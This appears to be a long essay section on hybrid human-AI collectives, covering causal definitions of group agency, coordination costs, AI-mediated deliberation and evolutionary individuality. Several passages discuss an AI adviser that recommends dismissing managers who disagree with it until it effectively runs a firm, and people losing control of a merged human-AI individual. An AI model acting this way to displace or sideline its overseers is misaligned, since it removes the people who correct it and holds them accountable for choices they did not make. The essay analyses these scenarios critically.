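Treating a group as one agent means replacing the detailed model with a simpler one, in which a single decision stands for the members' joint choices. A prime (′) marks the simpler model's events. The function τ (tau) translates detailed events into simple ones, and ω (omega) does the same for interventions. The simpler model is a valid "abstraction" if

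*P*(τ(*V*); *y*) = *P*(*V*′; ω(*y*))

for every intervention *y* that ω covers, including no intervention at all. Here *P*(*V*; *y*) is the set of probability distributions over events after *y*, one for each solution. So changing something in the real group and summarising the result must give the same answer as making the matching change to the imagined single agent. If it does, and the single decision-maker meets the definition of an agent, the group may be treated as one.

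A small example from the paper, adapted here to the procurement office, shows how a group can fail. An official and the assessor must each file contracts in an old or a new format. The office gains 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one and 0 if they differ, and both members want to maximise this gain. The events are the official's choice *D*₁, the assessor's choice *D*₂ and the gain. τ combines the two choices into one, *D*′ = (*D*₁, *D*₂), and leaves the gain unchanged. The intervention *y* sets the gains at 1, 2 and 0, and ω sets the same gains in the simpler model.

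A single agent choosing among the four pairs would always pick (new, new). The two real members have a second solution, (old, old), because either would lower the gain from 1 to 0 by switching alone. The left side of the equation therefore contains two results and the right side only one, so the members are not one agent even though they share a goal completely.

They would pass if each assumed the other would adapt, since both would then choose the new format. But this works only when one pair of choices is clearly best. If both formats were worth 2, the official might pick one and the assessor the other.

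### A goal that neither member has

A group can also have a goal that its members lack. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with actor-critic systems, a common design for AI that learns by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims only to make its errors small. The actor aims to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither aims at the reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. Kenton and colleagues suggested this reading in 2023 without arguing for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove it for a system that makes a single decision, whatever the chances of reward.

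An office could work the same way. Suppose an assessor cares only about predicting whether caterers will deliver on time, and an official always picks the caterer with the best prediction. The assessor gives one caterer a 60% chance and another 75%, so the official picks the second. If that caterer's cook leaves and its true chance falls to 50%, an accurate assessor lowers the prediction and the official switches. The pair pursues punctual meals although neither member does. However, the proof assumes that the critic (here, the assessor) predicts well after every change. An assessor trained on last year's deliveries would still predict 75%, and the office would keep the wrong caterer.

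The paper also proves that a group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: no member would change policy in any context, the simpler model keeps all the information the members' decisions depend on, and every change to the simpler model's rules matches some possible intervention on the real group. For example, an office whose software always accepts the lowest bid reacts to bids, but nothing makes it change its rule. Over a longer period, the office could qualify as a non-trivial agent if the city council rewrites the rule after a bad year and the analyst includes the council in the group.

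### How closely a country resembles one agent

Few real groups will satisfy the equation exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen's utility was

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution from the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total from all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens thus gain from some pollution at home but lose from too much of it, and they also lose from the world's total. The researchers lowered *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with the same kind of utility function. A neural network learned ω from 1,000 such interventions, and the researchers tested it on 500 others.

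| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error when assuming no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile and picks the level that gives a country's citizens the highest total utility. Algebra shows that the country is then exactly one agent, so the missing 5% comes from the network's imperfect learning. There is no such proof for median voting, but it did nearly as well.

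The random dictator's poor score is harder to interpret. This rule follows the wishes of one randomly drawn citizen in each country, so the result is hard to predict without knowing who was drawn, but each draw might still produce a country that acts with a clear purpose. A group can therefore score low because it is unpredictable, even if it has goals. The simulation also made success easier by giving citizens and countries utility functions of the same form, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

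### What an analyst has to know

To apply the definition, analysts need to know which decisions the members make and what each decision depends on. They also need a candidate goal, a standard of rationality, and a way to find out what happens when circumstances or policies change. They don't need to know how the members work internally. In a hybrid collective, the AI members are usually easier to test, because an analyst can copy the assessor, change its instructions and run it on the same thousand bids again. The officials are harder to test this way because they would remember the bids and might guess the purpose of the test.

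The models also describe groups that have reached an equilibrium, so they are of little use when members are still learning or keep cycling through strategies. An office whose software is updated every month may never reach equilibrium. Several utility functions can also fit the same behaviour, so a group can pass the test without it being clear exactly what the group wants.

Economists' methods for inferring preferences from choices need less information, because the analyst doesn't have to know the members' utilities beforehand. *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2022) defines a group as coordinated if its members' choices maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, Σ *μᵢUᵢ*, where the weight *μᵢ* is member *i*'s bargaining power. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives a test in which an analyst varies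 the constraints on the group, then uses a linear program to check whether any utilities would make all the responses efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. But the 2022 definition lets the weights change between observations, so two officials who took turns getting their way could count as coordinated without having a stable joint goal.

Another method is to look for information about a group's future that its members provide only jointly. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked groups of ten AI agents to propose numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and were told only "too high" or "too low", so if they all corrected in the same way, the total kept overshooting. To rule out coincidence, Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. One broke the link between each agent and its guesses,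 and the other shifted the agents' guesses in time so they no longer lined up.

Groups with plain instructions showed some joint structure over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. These differences complemented one another and served the target only when Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do. So a change in instructions can turn a loose collection of AI agents into a more integrated group. However, the target came from the game, so the experiment is evidence of integration but not of the group forming its own goals.

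### Three criteria for human-machine groups

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* focuses on how the people and AI in a group are connected. It assumes that agency depends on what the whole system can do, so not every part needs to be conscious. It argues that a human-machine system is a collective agent if its parts are deeply integrated and meet three criteria, and that some systems could satisfy these conditions.

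- **Goal alignment:** the parts share goals that guide what they do together, and the AI keeps to human values as circumstances change.
- **Functional complementarity:** people and AI contribute different abilities, as when software finds patterns in medical images and a doctor judges the patient's situation.
- **Stable interactivity:** the parts keep adjusting to each other reliably, and recover from errors.

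Deep integration requires strong equivalence, in which continuous feedback in both directions joins the human and AI processes into one. A doctor and an AI working side by side might reach the same diagnoses as a team of doctors, but the paper calls this weak equivalence. A collective agent also needs a common goal, so several AI traders that only share market data would not qualify.

One objection, known as cognitive bloat, is that a scholar who relies on a search engine would seem to form an agent with the company's servers. The paper replies that a part must be constitutive, meaning inseparable from the system's design and indispensable to how it processes information, whereas a calculator only helps. The philosopher Robert Rupert argued that human memory and notebooks work too differently to be the same kind of thing, since old memories interfere with new ones but old notebook entries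 do not. The paper answers that an AI system is less like a notebook in this respect, because it can change in response to its users and change them in turn.

Another objection is that people and AI cannot understand each other. An AI system can calculate a defendant's risk of reoffending, but critics doubt that it can grasp the weight of the defendant's remorse. The paper responds that human judges also infer remorse from signs, often with bias. It adds that acting together requires reliable responses to one another, not shared experience. For example, a radiologist can learn when to trust an AI's confidence, and the AI can improve from the radiologist's corrections.

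One can accept all this without concluding that the group is a new agent. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, also sees language models as part of how people think and act, but treats them as extending human agency. On that view, the procurement office is two people acting with an unusually responsive medium. It would be hard to describe the office this way if it consistently pursued a goal that neither official had.

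### Whether the criteria are too easy to meet

The three criteria alone are too easy to meet. A householder and a thermostat both work to keep a room at 20 degrees, the thermostat does its part while the householder sleeps, and they may have adjusted to each other for years. The requirement for a constitutive part has to exclude them, but it is much less clear than the criteria. The paper describes measuring strong equivalence as a major challenge. It is also not obvious that any part of an office is inseparable, since the city can replace both its officials and its software. It would make more sense to call the assessor's role indispensable, whichever system fills it.

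In other respects the criteria are too strict. They require the AI to follow society's ethical norms and serve people's long-term interests, so a gang of fraudsters with an AI accountant would fail even if it pursued money with perfect consistency. The paper also defines hybrid agents as systems in which people keep control of the goals. A cyborg Leviathan whose AI parts had taken control of the goals would not count, however single-minded it was.

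The causal examples are also evidence against using goal alignment as a test. The official and the assessor with two filing formats share a goal but are not one agent. The actor and the critic do act as one agent, although they don't share that agent's goal. The criteria are more convincing as a description of a hybrid collective that works well and stays under human control.

### Agency as a matter of degree

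In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to sense, process and act on information as a matter of degree, rather than drawing a line between agents and everything else. They compare systems in three "spaces": one for living things without neurons, one for neural systems and their artificial counterparts, and one for combinations of people and AI. A system's position in a space is relative and has no units, so it is more useful for comparison than for measurement.

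In the neural space, artificial systems tend to have high computational complexity but little agency. The space also includes mixed groups of animals and machines. Halloy and colleagues put robots among insects. The insects accepted the robots as members, and the robots could influence the group's decisions even when outnumbered.

The human-AI space compares systems by the AI's cognitive complexity, how much control people keep and the depth of exchange between people and AI. A robot vacuum cleaner is an "instrumental" partner. A language model that works as a collaborator is "co-operative", and the partnership lasts only while its goals and the user's overlap. An "integrated" hybrid spreads perception and decisions across the person and the AI. It can correct mistakes quickly if the person stays in control, but can amplify them otherwise. Most of the examples are pairs, so the space applies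 to a whole office only by analogy. Solé and colleagues warn that close integration need not produce a stable larger individual, which requires ways to align incentives and suppress conflict.

One proposed measure of agency is based on survival. A system's agency is |∂*J*/∂*π*|, where *J*(*π*) is its expected distance from collapse over some period when it follows policy *π*. In other words, agency is how much a change of policy would affect that distance. A small caterer that one bad contract could bankrupt therefore scores higher than a procurement office that the law keeps open whatever it buys, even if the office makes more consistent decisions. The measure captures whether a system has a stake in what it does, which List and Pettit's conditions leave out.

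### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who founded a complex systems research group at Charles University in Prague, wants a theory that covers a group and its members together. His *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) considers cases where it helps to treat both a whole and its parts as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. The whole can have much less agency than its parts, as a university's tea appreciation society has much less than the people in it.

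Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks good mathematics for such cases and sets three requirements for a theory that would provide it. The theory should use the same kind of object at every level, so that agents combine into an agent rather than something else, such as a contract. It should be able to describe real situations, including a group that gains agency at its members' expense. Its objects should also represent something like beliefs and goals.

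Existing theories meet some of these requirements. In the AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says that social choice theory describes how members shape a group's decision, but cannot easily express a corporation's wish for more loyal employees. Market models allow influence in both directions between a group and its members, but traders in them interact mostly by buying and selling, whereas colleagues also advise one another and make side deals. He has more hope for active inference, a theory of the brain that expresses both perception and action as beliefs.

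The causal definition of 2026 represents a group and a member by the same kind of object and assigns goals to both. But its simpler model replaces the members with the group, so no single model includes both a group and a member with conflicting aims.

A reader of Kulveit's post doubted that a single formal theory was the right goal, since economists and psychologists, for example, combine many tools to understand complex systems. Kulveit replied that AI safety has a special need for mathematics, because a precise account of how values should develop would hold up better as AI becomes more intelligent. Few people work on such questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an overview that includes his work, estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

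Until a better theory exists, whether a mixed group counts as a collective agent will depend partly on the model the analyst chooses. The research agenda *a phylogeny of agents* imagines a fully automated firm that one observer describes as a market, another as a prediction system and a third as a utility maximiser. It argues that the same firm could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. Analysts can narrow the choice by intervening on the group and observing how it responds, because descriptions that predict different responses cannot all be right.

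### Testing the procurement office

For the office with two officials and an AI assessor, three kinds of observation would be informative.

| Observation | Evidence for a collective agent | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A member leaves and another takes over | Awards keep serving the same goal | Awards follow the newcomer's tastes |
| The city changes the incentives | Awards shift as one consistent buyer's would | Members adjust in conflicting ways, or not at all |
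| The office seems to have a goal that no member holds | It finds new ways to reach the goal when something blocks the old one | The pattern disappears when circumstances change |

Replacing members is the easiest test to run. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit sees no reason a corporation could not gradually move its thinking from people to AI and remain an agent, so replacing an official with software need not end a collective agent. But a rigid rulebook also survives a change of staff. And if the city swaps the assessor for another company's model, the awards may stay the same only because the two models make similar mistakes, as Kohli's AI judges did. A stronger test is to bring in a newcomer known to have different preferences.

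Changing the incentives helps to distinguish an agent from a group that follows fixed rules. Suppose a late delivery of school meals costs the city €30,000. One caterer charges €100,000 and has a 20% chance of being late, and another charges €106,000 and has a 5% chance. The expected costs are €106,000 and €107,500, so a buyer who wants the lowest total cost picks the first. If the cost of lateness doubles, the expected costs become €112,000 and €109,000, and the same buyer switches to the second. An office that reliably switched like this, whoever was on duty, would look like one agent. The analyst should also run the assessor alone. If its recommendations always match the awards, even when the officials' preferences change, the agent may be the assessor rather than the office.

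A goal that no member holds would be the most striking evidence of a collective agent, but it is also the easiest kind to see where it doesn't exist. Suppose the city's awards always leave at least three caterers in business, although nobody asked for this outcome and neither the officials nor the assessor values it when tested separately. The pattern might be a by-product of splitting contracts into small lots. To find out, the city could combine the lots for a year. If the office then began to favour the weakest caterer in other ways, even at a higher price, the evidence for a goal would be much stronger.

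An office whose awards depend on which official is on duty would probably fail the incentive test. It would do better if its members compared new awards with old ones and corrected each other's errors. The result may also differ by type of decision. The office might act as one agent when it buys school meals, which all three members review, but not when it buys road repairs, which each official handles alone.

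## How hybrid collectives form

Some hybrid collectives are deliberate, such as the one the city formed when it bought an AI assessor for its procurement office, a new firm that starts with few people and many agents, or a system that helps a group agree on a common position. A hybrid collective can also form without anybody choosing it. A firm may drift into one by taking good advice, and people's personal agents may create one by dealing with each other.

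### When advice turns into decisions

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg explains how "creeping cyborgization" could reach management. A company's AI adviser gives good advice, so managers who ignore it get worse results and the share price suffers. The adviser then recommends dismissing those managers, and companies that follow this advice do better than those that don't. Over time the AI makes more and more of the decisions, although managers still sign them.

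A hybrid collective can form through small steps. Suppose half of a company's managers ignore its AI adviser, and each year the company replaces a fifth of those who still ignore it with people who follow it. The share who ignore it falls from 50% to 16% in five years and to 5% in ten, although nobody decided that the AI should run the company.

Experiments support the premise that people do worse when they ignore a better adviser. In the 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI, when the AI was better than the people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. The later steps are less certain, and Sandberg gives no data on dismissals or share prices. A manager's results depend heavily on luck, so a company may struggle to tell who is doing badly because they ignore the adviser, but it can easily count how often each manager disagrees with the adviser. A company that dismissed people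 for disagreeing often would also lose those who were right to disagree, such as an official who knows that a bidder's depot has burned down.

Speed can also push decisions towards AI. Sandberg describes drone pilots whose job is increasingly to approve what the software proposes and take the blame if something goes wrong. Military officers have told him that they want to keep people in the loop but would remove them if their adversaries did. Even suspecting that an adversary has removed people is a reason to build a system that can work without them.

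He thinks adoption is slow mainly because staff protect their jobs. He contrasts the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that measures oxygen in the blood, with keyhole surgery. The oximeter spread through the world's intensive care units in about ten years because it left everyone's work unchanged. Keyhole surgery took about a generation of surgeons to spread because they had to learn to work differently. An AI adviser may spread more like the oximeter, since a manager who receives its recommendations keeps the same title and meetings and still signs off on decisions.

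Legal rules can also slow the change. Sandberg expects doctors and lawyers to lobby for laws that reserve medical and legal advice for people, and he points out that Germany still requires signatures and seals on certain contracts. But a person who is required to sign may still let an AI make the decision. Governments will probably change more slowly than companies, because a badly advised country rarely ceases to exist and few new countries appear to compete with it.

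How far this has gone is hard to measure. Sandberg says that AI went from useless to helpful for his research within a few months, though he still doesn't trust all its results. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, grades the ties between people and AI on five levels. He considers it common for AI to organise information while people keep control of goals and evaluation. He describes stable routines in which each side's next step regularly depends on the other's as only "emerging". These grades are Shi's judgments, not survey results, but they suggest that most use of AI has not yet reached the stage at which managers mainly approve its decisions.

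### New firms with few people

Sandberg expects new companies to make the most radical changes, because they have no existing staff to resist. Middle managers at existing companies might gladly replace "unruly engineers" with AI, but not themselves. In his example, a dismissed engineer with a million virtual employees has to supply only the will to start a company and perhaps some capital. Sandberg thinks such companies will win in the long run, which "might actually not be terribly long".

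The falling price of AI work makes this more plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The report also lists tasks AI can already do at a high price, including rewriting Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks. The Procter & Gamble experiment is further evidence, since one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it.

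This is evidence that a small firm could do a large firm's work, but not that small firms are replacing large ones. Genewein and colleagues expect AI work to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. If so, an old firm could rent the same agents at the same price, and a new firm's only advantage would be having fewer people to persuade. Customers might gain more from this competition than founders would.

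New firms also face delays that intelligence cannot remove. Ships take weeks to cross the Pacific, regulators take time to test new designs, and a school-meals company with a million virtual employees still needs a kitchen and cooks.

### Transaction costs and the size of a collective

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another on the market. He answered that using a market has costs, such as the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and writing a contract. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm avoids some of them by employing people and directing their work, but managing people has costs too. In Coase's theory, a firm grows until arranging one more task inside it costs as much as arranging it through the market.

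A simple model shows how coordination limits size. Suppose each member of a group adds 10 units of value and each pair of members costs *c* units to coordinate. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so its surplus is

*S*(*n*) = 10*n* − *c* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The value grows in proportion to the number of members, but the number of pairs grows faster. A newcomer to a group of *n* adds 10 units of value and *n* new pairs, so is worth adding only while *cn* is less than 10.

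| Members | Surplus if each pair costs 1 | Surplus if each pair costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 10 | 55 | 77.5 |
| 15 | 45 | 97.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 105 |
| 30 | −135 | 82.5 |

At a coordination cost of 1 per pair, the surplus peaks at 55 with 10 members, and an eleventh would add nothing. Halving the cost raises the best size to 20 members and the peak surplus to 105. If AI lowers this cost, for example by keeping shared records or translating between specialists, larger groups become worthwhile.

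A group can also grow larger if fewer pairs of members need to coordinate. If every member deals only with one coordinator, a group of *n* has *n* − 1 channels. If each channel reduces the surplus by 1, the surplus is 9*n* + 1, which keeps rising as the group grows. Human coordinators run out of time as members are added, but an AI coordinator could deal with far more of them. However, the coordinator then influences all the other members, so its mistakes reach everyone.

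AI won't necessarily make firms larger, because it can also make markets easier to use. Suppose a firm needs a brochure. Supervising an employee who designs it takes six hours, while finding and contracting an outside designer takes eight, so the firm does the work itself. If AI cuts the six hours to three and the eight to two, the firm hires the outside designer instead. AI could produce giant firms in one industry and networks of one-person firms in another, depending on whether it saves more time on management or on contracting.

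### What it costs to pass work between agents

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) adapts Coase's idea to groups of AI agents. It defines "contextual transaction cost" as the cost of making what one agent knows about a task usable by another. Human colleagues can rely on shared history and informal corrections, but agents have to write down, shorten, retrieve and check what they pass on. For example, if one agent summarizes a catering bid for the agent that scores it, the summary may omit that the cook is leaving in June.

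For each step in a workflow, the cost is a weighted sum of six burdens:

*CTC* = *w*₁*τ* + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃*C* + *w*₄*D* + *w*₅*V* + *w*₆*G*.

Here *τ* stands for the text processed and the delay, *H* for a handoff between agents, *C* for information lost in shortening, *D* for drift in meaning, *V* for checking and *G* for governance, such as managing permissions. Liu then measures a group's efficiency as its quality times its chance of success, divided by a term that rises with cost.

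Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation. Compared with a single agent, a committee that debated in ordinary prose scored 12.7 points lower on efficiency, and a hierarchy with a manager scored 7.9 points lower. Agents that shared a common record of the task and its evidence scored 7.6 points higher, and a system that changed its organisation to suit each task scored 11.4 points higher. When agents debated in prose, the best group size was one, even if their errors were only weakly correlated. With more structured communication, the best size was between five and ten. These results follow from the benefits and drawbacks that Liu built into the simulation, so they show what the theory implies more than how real agents behave.

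Liu's tests with real language models were much smaller. Liu ran each form of organisation 12 times on commercial models and 8 times on open-source ones. The tasks covered software repair, answering questions about documents, legal review and literature synthesis.

| Organisation | Quality, commercial models | Efficiency, commercial models | Quality, open-source models | Efficiency, open-source models |
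|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 92.0 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 41.0 |
| Pipeline of agents | 89.0 | 39.9 | 76.2 | 29.1 |
| Shared record | 94.1 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 26.4 |
| Organisation chosen per task | 92.6 | 53.6 | 75.9 | 32.4 |

A single agent was the most efficient option for both open-source and commercial models, partly because the measure penalises coordination. The weaker open-source models gained up to 7.6 points of quality from working in groups, while the commercial ones gained at most 2. If that pattern held in larger tests, better models would make teams of agents less useful for small tasks, and a new firm might need fewer agents than Sandberg imagines. But the tasks were short, and the commercial models were small ones from 2025. A job too large for one agent to keep track of could still require many.

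Cheaper computing reduces only some of these costs. In the earlier example, where each pair costs 1 to coordinate, suppose half of that is computing and half is a person's time for checking. If the price of computing falls fourfold each year, after three years computing costs 1/64 of what it did and the total is about 0.51 per pair. The best group size has then risen from 10 to about 20, but further price falls will hardly change it because people's time now makes up nearly all of the cost. To grow much larger, the group would have to let AI do the checking. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect tasks that still require people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

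Liu's answer is an "interface organization", a designed connection between the agents and the people who remain accountable for their work. It specifies what evidence must accompany an agent's output, which actions the agent may take and where a person must judge. A law firm might require an agent to cite the passage it relied on whenever it flags a clause, so that a lawyer can check it in a minute instead of rereading the contract. People still check the agents' work, but with less effort.

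### Personal agents that deal with each other

Personal agents could form a collective among people who don't work together. Sandberg imagines everyone with a small swarm of AIs that arrange meetings, negotiate, and settle disputes through AI arbitrators. Each agent serves its owner well, so people hand over more tasks, but the agents' dealings with one another add up to a system that no owner designed.

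Suppose the parents of 200 schoolchildren each have an agent that asks the caterer's agent for a small change to the menu. One parent wants less salt, another no fish on Mondays, and a third a cheaper dessert. The caterer's agent looks for a menu that satisfies as many requests as possible, and the parents' agents trade concessions. The school ends up with a menu, possibly an excellent one, that no parent proposed and nobody discussed as a whole. Sandberg worries that larger networks could come to optimise for something that no person or AI values.

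Low transaction costs also drive this process. Two hundred parents form 19,900 pairs, too many for each pair to talk privately, but their agents could hold all those conversations in an afternoon. A school could limit the effect by holding a meeting about the menu or by requiring parents to approve any agreement that affects other families. The effect could also be smaller if agents from rival companies cannot work together, or if owners refuse to let their agents make commitments.

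There is less evidence for this route than for the others. Sandberg offers a thought experiment. Antikythera's research programme *Agentworld* goes further and expects communication between agents to make up "the vast majority of socially significant interactions". It presents this as a premise for new research and gives no measurements.

### The Habermas Machine

Designers can also deliberately build a hybrid collective. The best-documented case is the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator. Google DeepMind researchers and others named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the mediator could help small groups in the United Kingdom reach agreement, in experiments with 5,734 participants.

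A typical group had five members and discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. The system produced several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and the members ranked them.
3. The members privately criticised the winning statement.
4. The system wrote revised statements, and the members ranked those.
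5. The members chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Before showing the members any statements, the system ran a simulated election. One language model wrote many candidate statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings.

An invented example shows why this favours compromise. Five people discuss school meals and rank three statements: "meat every day", "meat on three days" and "no meat". Two people rank them in that order, two rank them in the reverse order, and the fifth prefers three days, then every day, then none. Only one person puts "meat on three days" first, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two. Rules such as the Schulze method, one option for the system, always choose the statement that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one.

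Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, an extra member acted as mediator and earned a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the human's, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but not fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The human mediators were trained for the task but were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism, so the experiment does not show that the system can beat a professional mediator.

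Members' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one minority member joining the majority in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. However, groups also converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement, so the effect may be due more to mediation than to AI.

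Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which suggests that their criticisms had an effect. Even so, members' views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions and covered nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the AI's statements had caused such shifts, but their test could have missed a small effect. Even a small effect would matter if one system mediated for a whole country, because it would push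 every group in the same direction.

### Criticism and later work on AI mediation

According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants might accept the system's statements because they trust it to be objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. One such choice is the voting rule, since a different rule could select a different statement from the same rankings. An experiment could test their explanation by giving groups identical statements and telling some groups that a person wrote them.

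Another critic, Palomo Hernández (2025), argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the procedure gives people a secondary role. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, holds that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. In the experiments, members never spoke to one another, so they could not learn whom a policy had affected or build the trust that a later compromise might need. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose these benefits. They add that the system does not check facts, so a misinformed group may agree on something false.

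*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* (2026), an essay by Tessler and ten others, considers what larger groups would need. It starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, the difficulty of achieving equality, mass participation and careful deliberation together. A national vote gives many people an equal say but involves little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly lets only a few people deliberate as equals. An AI mediator might make it easier to achieve all three because each participant would deal with the mediator instead of with everyone else. A thousand people would need only a thousand channels to a mediator, compared with 499,500 to connect every pair. This remains a prediction, because the experiments tested groups of no more than five.

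According to the essay, the simulated election could also be unfair in a less visible way, because it depends on predicted rankings that may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They would nominally have an equal vote, but the system would more often cast it wrongly. Letting members rank the finalists themselves helps only if a statement they like has survived the simulated election.

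A common position does not make a group an agent, either. Members chose between whole statements, so each statement could be coherent. But the assembly had no procedure for keeping its statements consistent with one another and no power to act on them.

### Whether people and AI could become one evolutionary individual

In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that people and AI could merge more deeply than the members of any firm or assembly. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints a passage in which they compare this to major transitions in evolution, when separate living things became parts of a larger one. For example, single cells formed multicellular bodies, and much earlier, two kinds of microbe combined to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. After such a transition, natural selection acts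 on the whole.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg see as early signs of a hybrid collective. AI already influences how people choose partners, careers and education. People train AI, which then changes their behaviour, and they increasingly depend on it for memory and decisions. In the possible future Rainey and Hochberg describe, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information.

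Mutual dependence is not enough to make humans and AI one individual. Farmers and wheat depend on each other without forming one. Selection can act on combinations of people and AI only if they differ from one another, produce new combinations that resemble them, and succeed or fail because of the traits they pass on. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested that copying algorithms from parents' devices to their children's could meet the requirement of inheritance, because each family would then pass on a pairing of human and AI traits.

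Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, examines three arrangements against these conditions.

| Arrangement | Would the human-AI combination reproduce? |
|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that companies retrain and update | No, although they could change which people succeed |
| AI systems that copy themselves, vary and form partnerships with people | Yes, if the partnerships became stable and their interests aligned |
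| AI that parents pass on to their children | Yes, if a social rule made the transfer reliable |

He places today's large language models in the first row. Families pass on devices, subscriptions and data, but he regards this as ordinary cultural transmission. By his conditions, people and AI are therefore not yet an evolutionary individual. Inheritance through families would also be slow, because a human generation lasts decades while companies replace their models within months.

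Firms might meet the conditions sooner. They vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in portable AI. A copy of the AI could then start a new firm, recruit new people and operate much like its parent. Competition would favour the firms that produced the most successful copies. Those firms would tend to keep staff who complied with the AI's routines, a result that Sandberg's adviser also produces by recommending dismissals.

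A formula from animal breeding, *R* = *h*²*S*, shows what such a process needs. *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, *h*² is the share of that advantage their offspring inherit, and *R* is the improvement in the next generation. Suppose cities copy only those procurement offices that save 8% more than average. If the copies inherit half of that advantage, the next generation saves 4% more than the previous average. But if the software company sends every office the same update each night and erases what each had learned, *h*² falls to zero, and so does the improvement. Centralised AI may therefore prevent this kind of evolution among its users while making them more dependent on it.

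It is also unclear what would be evolving. The new firm in Rainey's example inherits its parent's AI but recruits different people. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* discusses a similar difficulty with human groups, which don't divide the work of reproduction as a queen bee and her workers do. The biologists Dinah Davison and Richard Michod respond by treating linked sets of traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game, as the things that evolve. On that approach, the firm's routines would evolve in Rainey's example, and its people would be more like an environment in which the routines spread than parts of a new individual.

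If a combined individual emerged, people would not necessarily control it. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. Hochberg is calmer, and says in the institute's release that many such transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life.

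An evolutionary individual also need not think or have goals as a whole. Shi points out that many biological collectives evolve as units without forming a single mind, and that people and AI could integrate their thinking without becoming a unit of selection. He reserves his highest level for a person and an AI that jointly maintain and revise a record of events over time and use it across many kinds of thinking. He considers this "not established". A line of firms could thus evolve through copied AI even if each firm still had conflicting goals.

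## How a hybrid collective acts, and who answers for it

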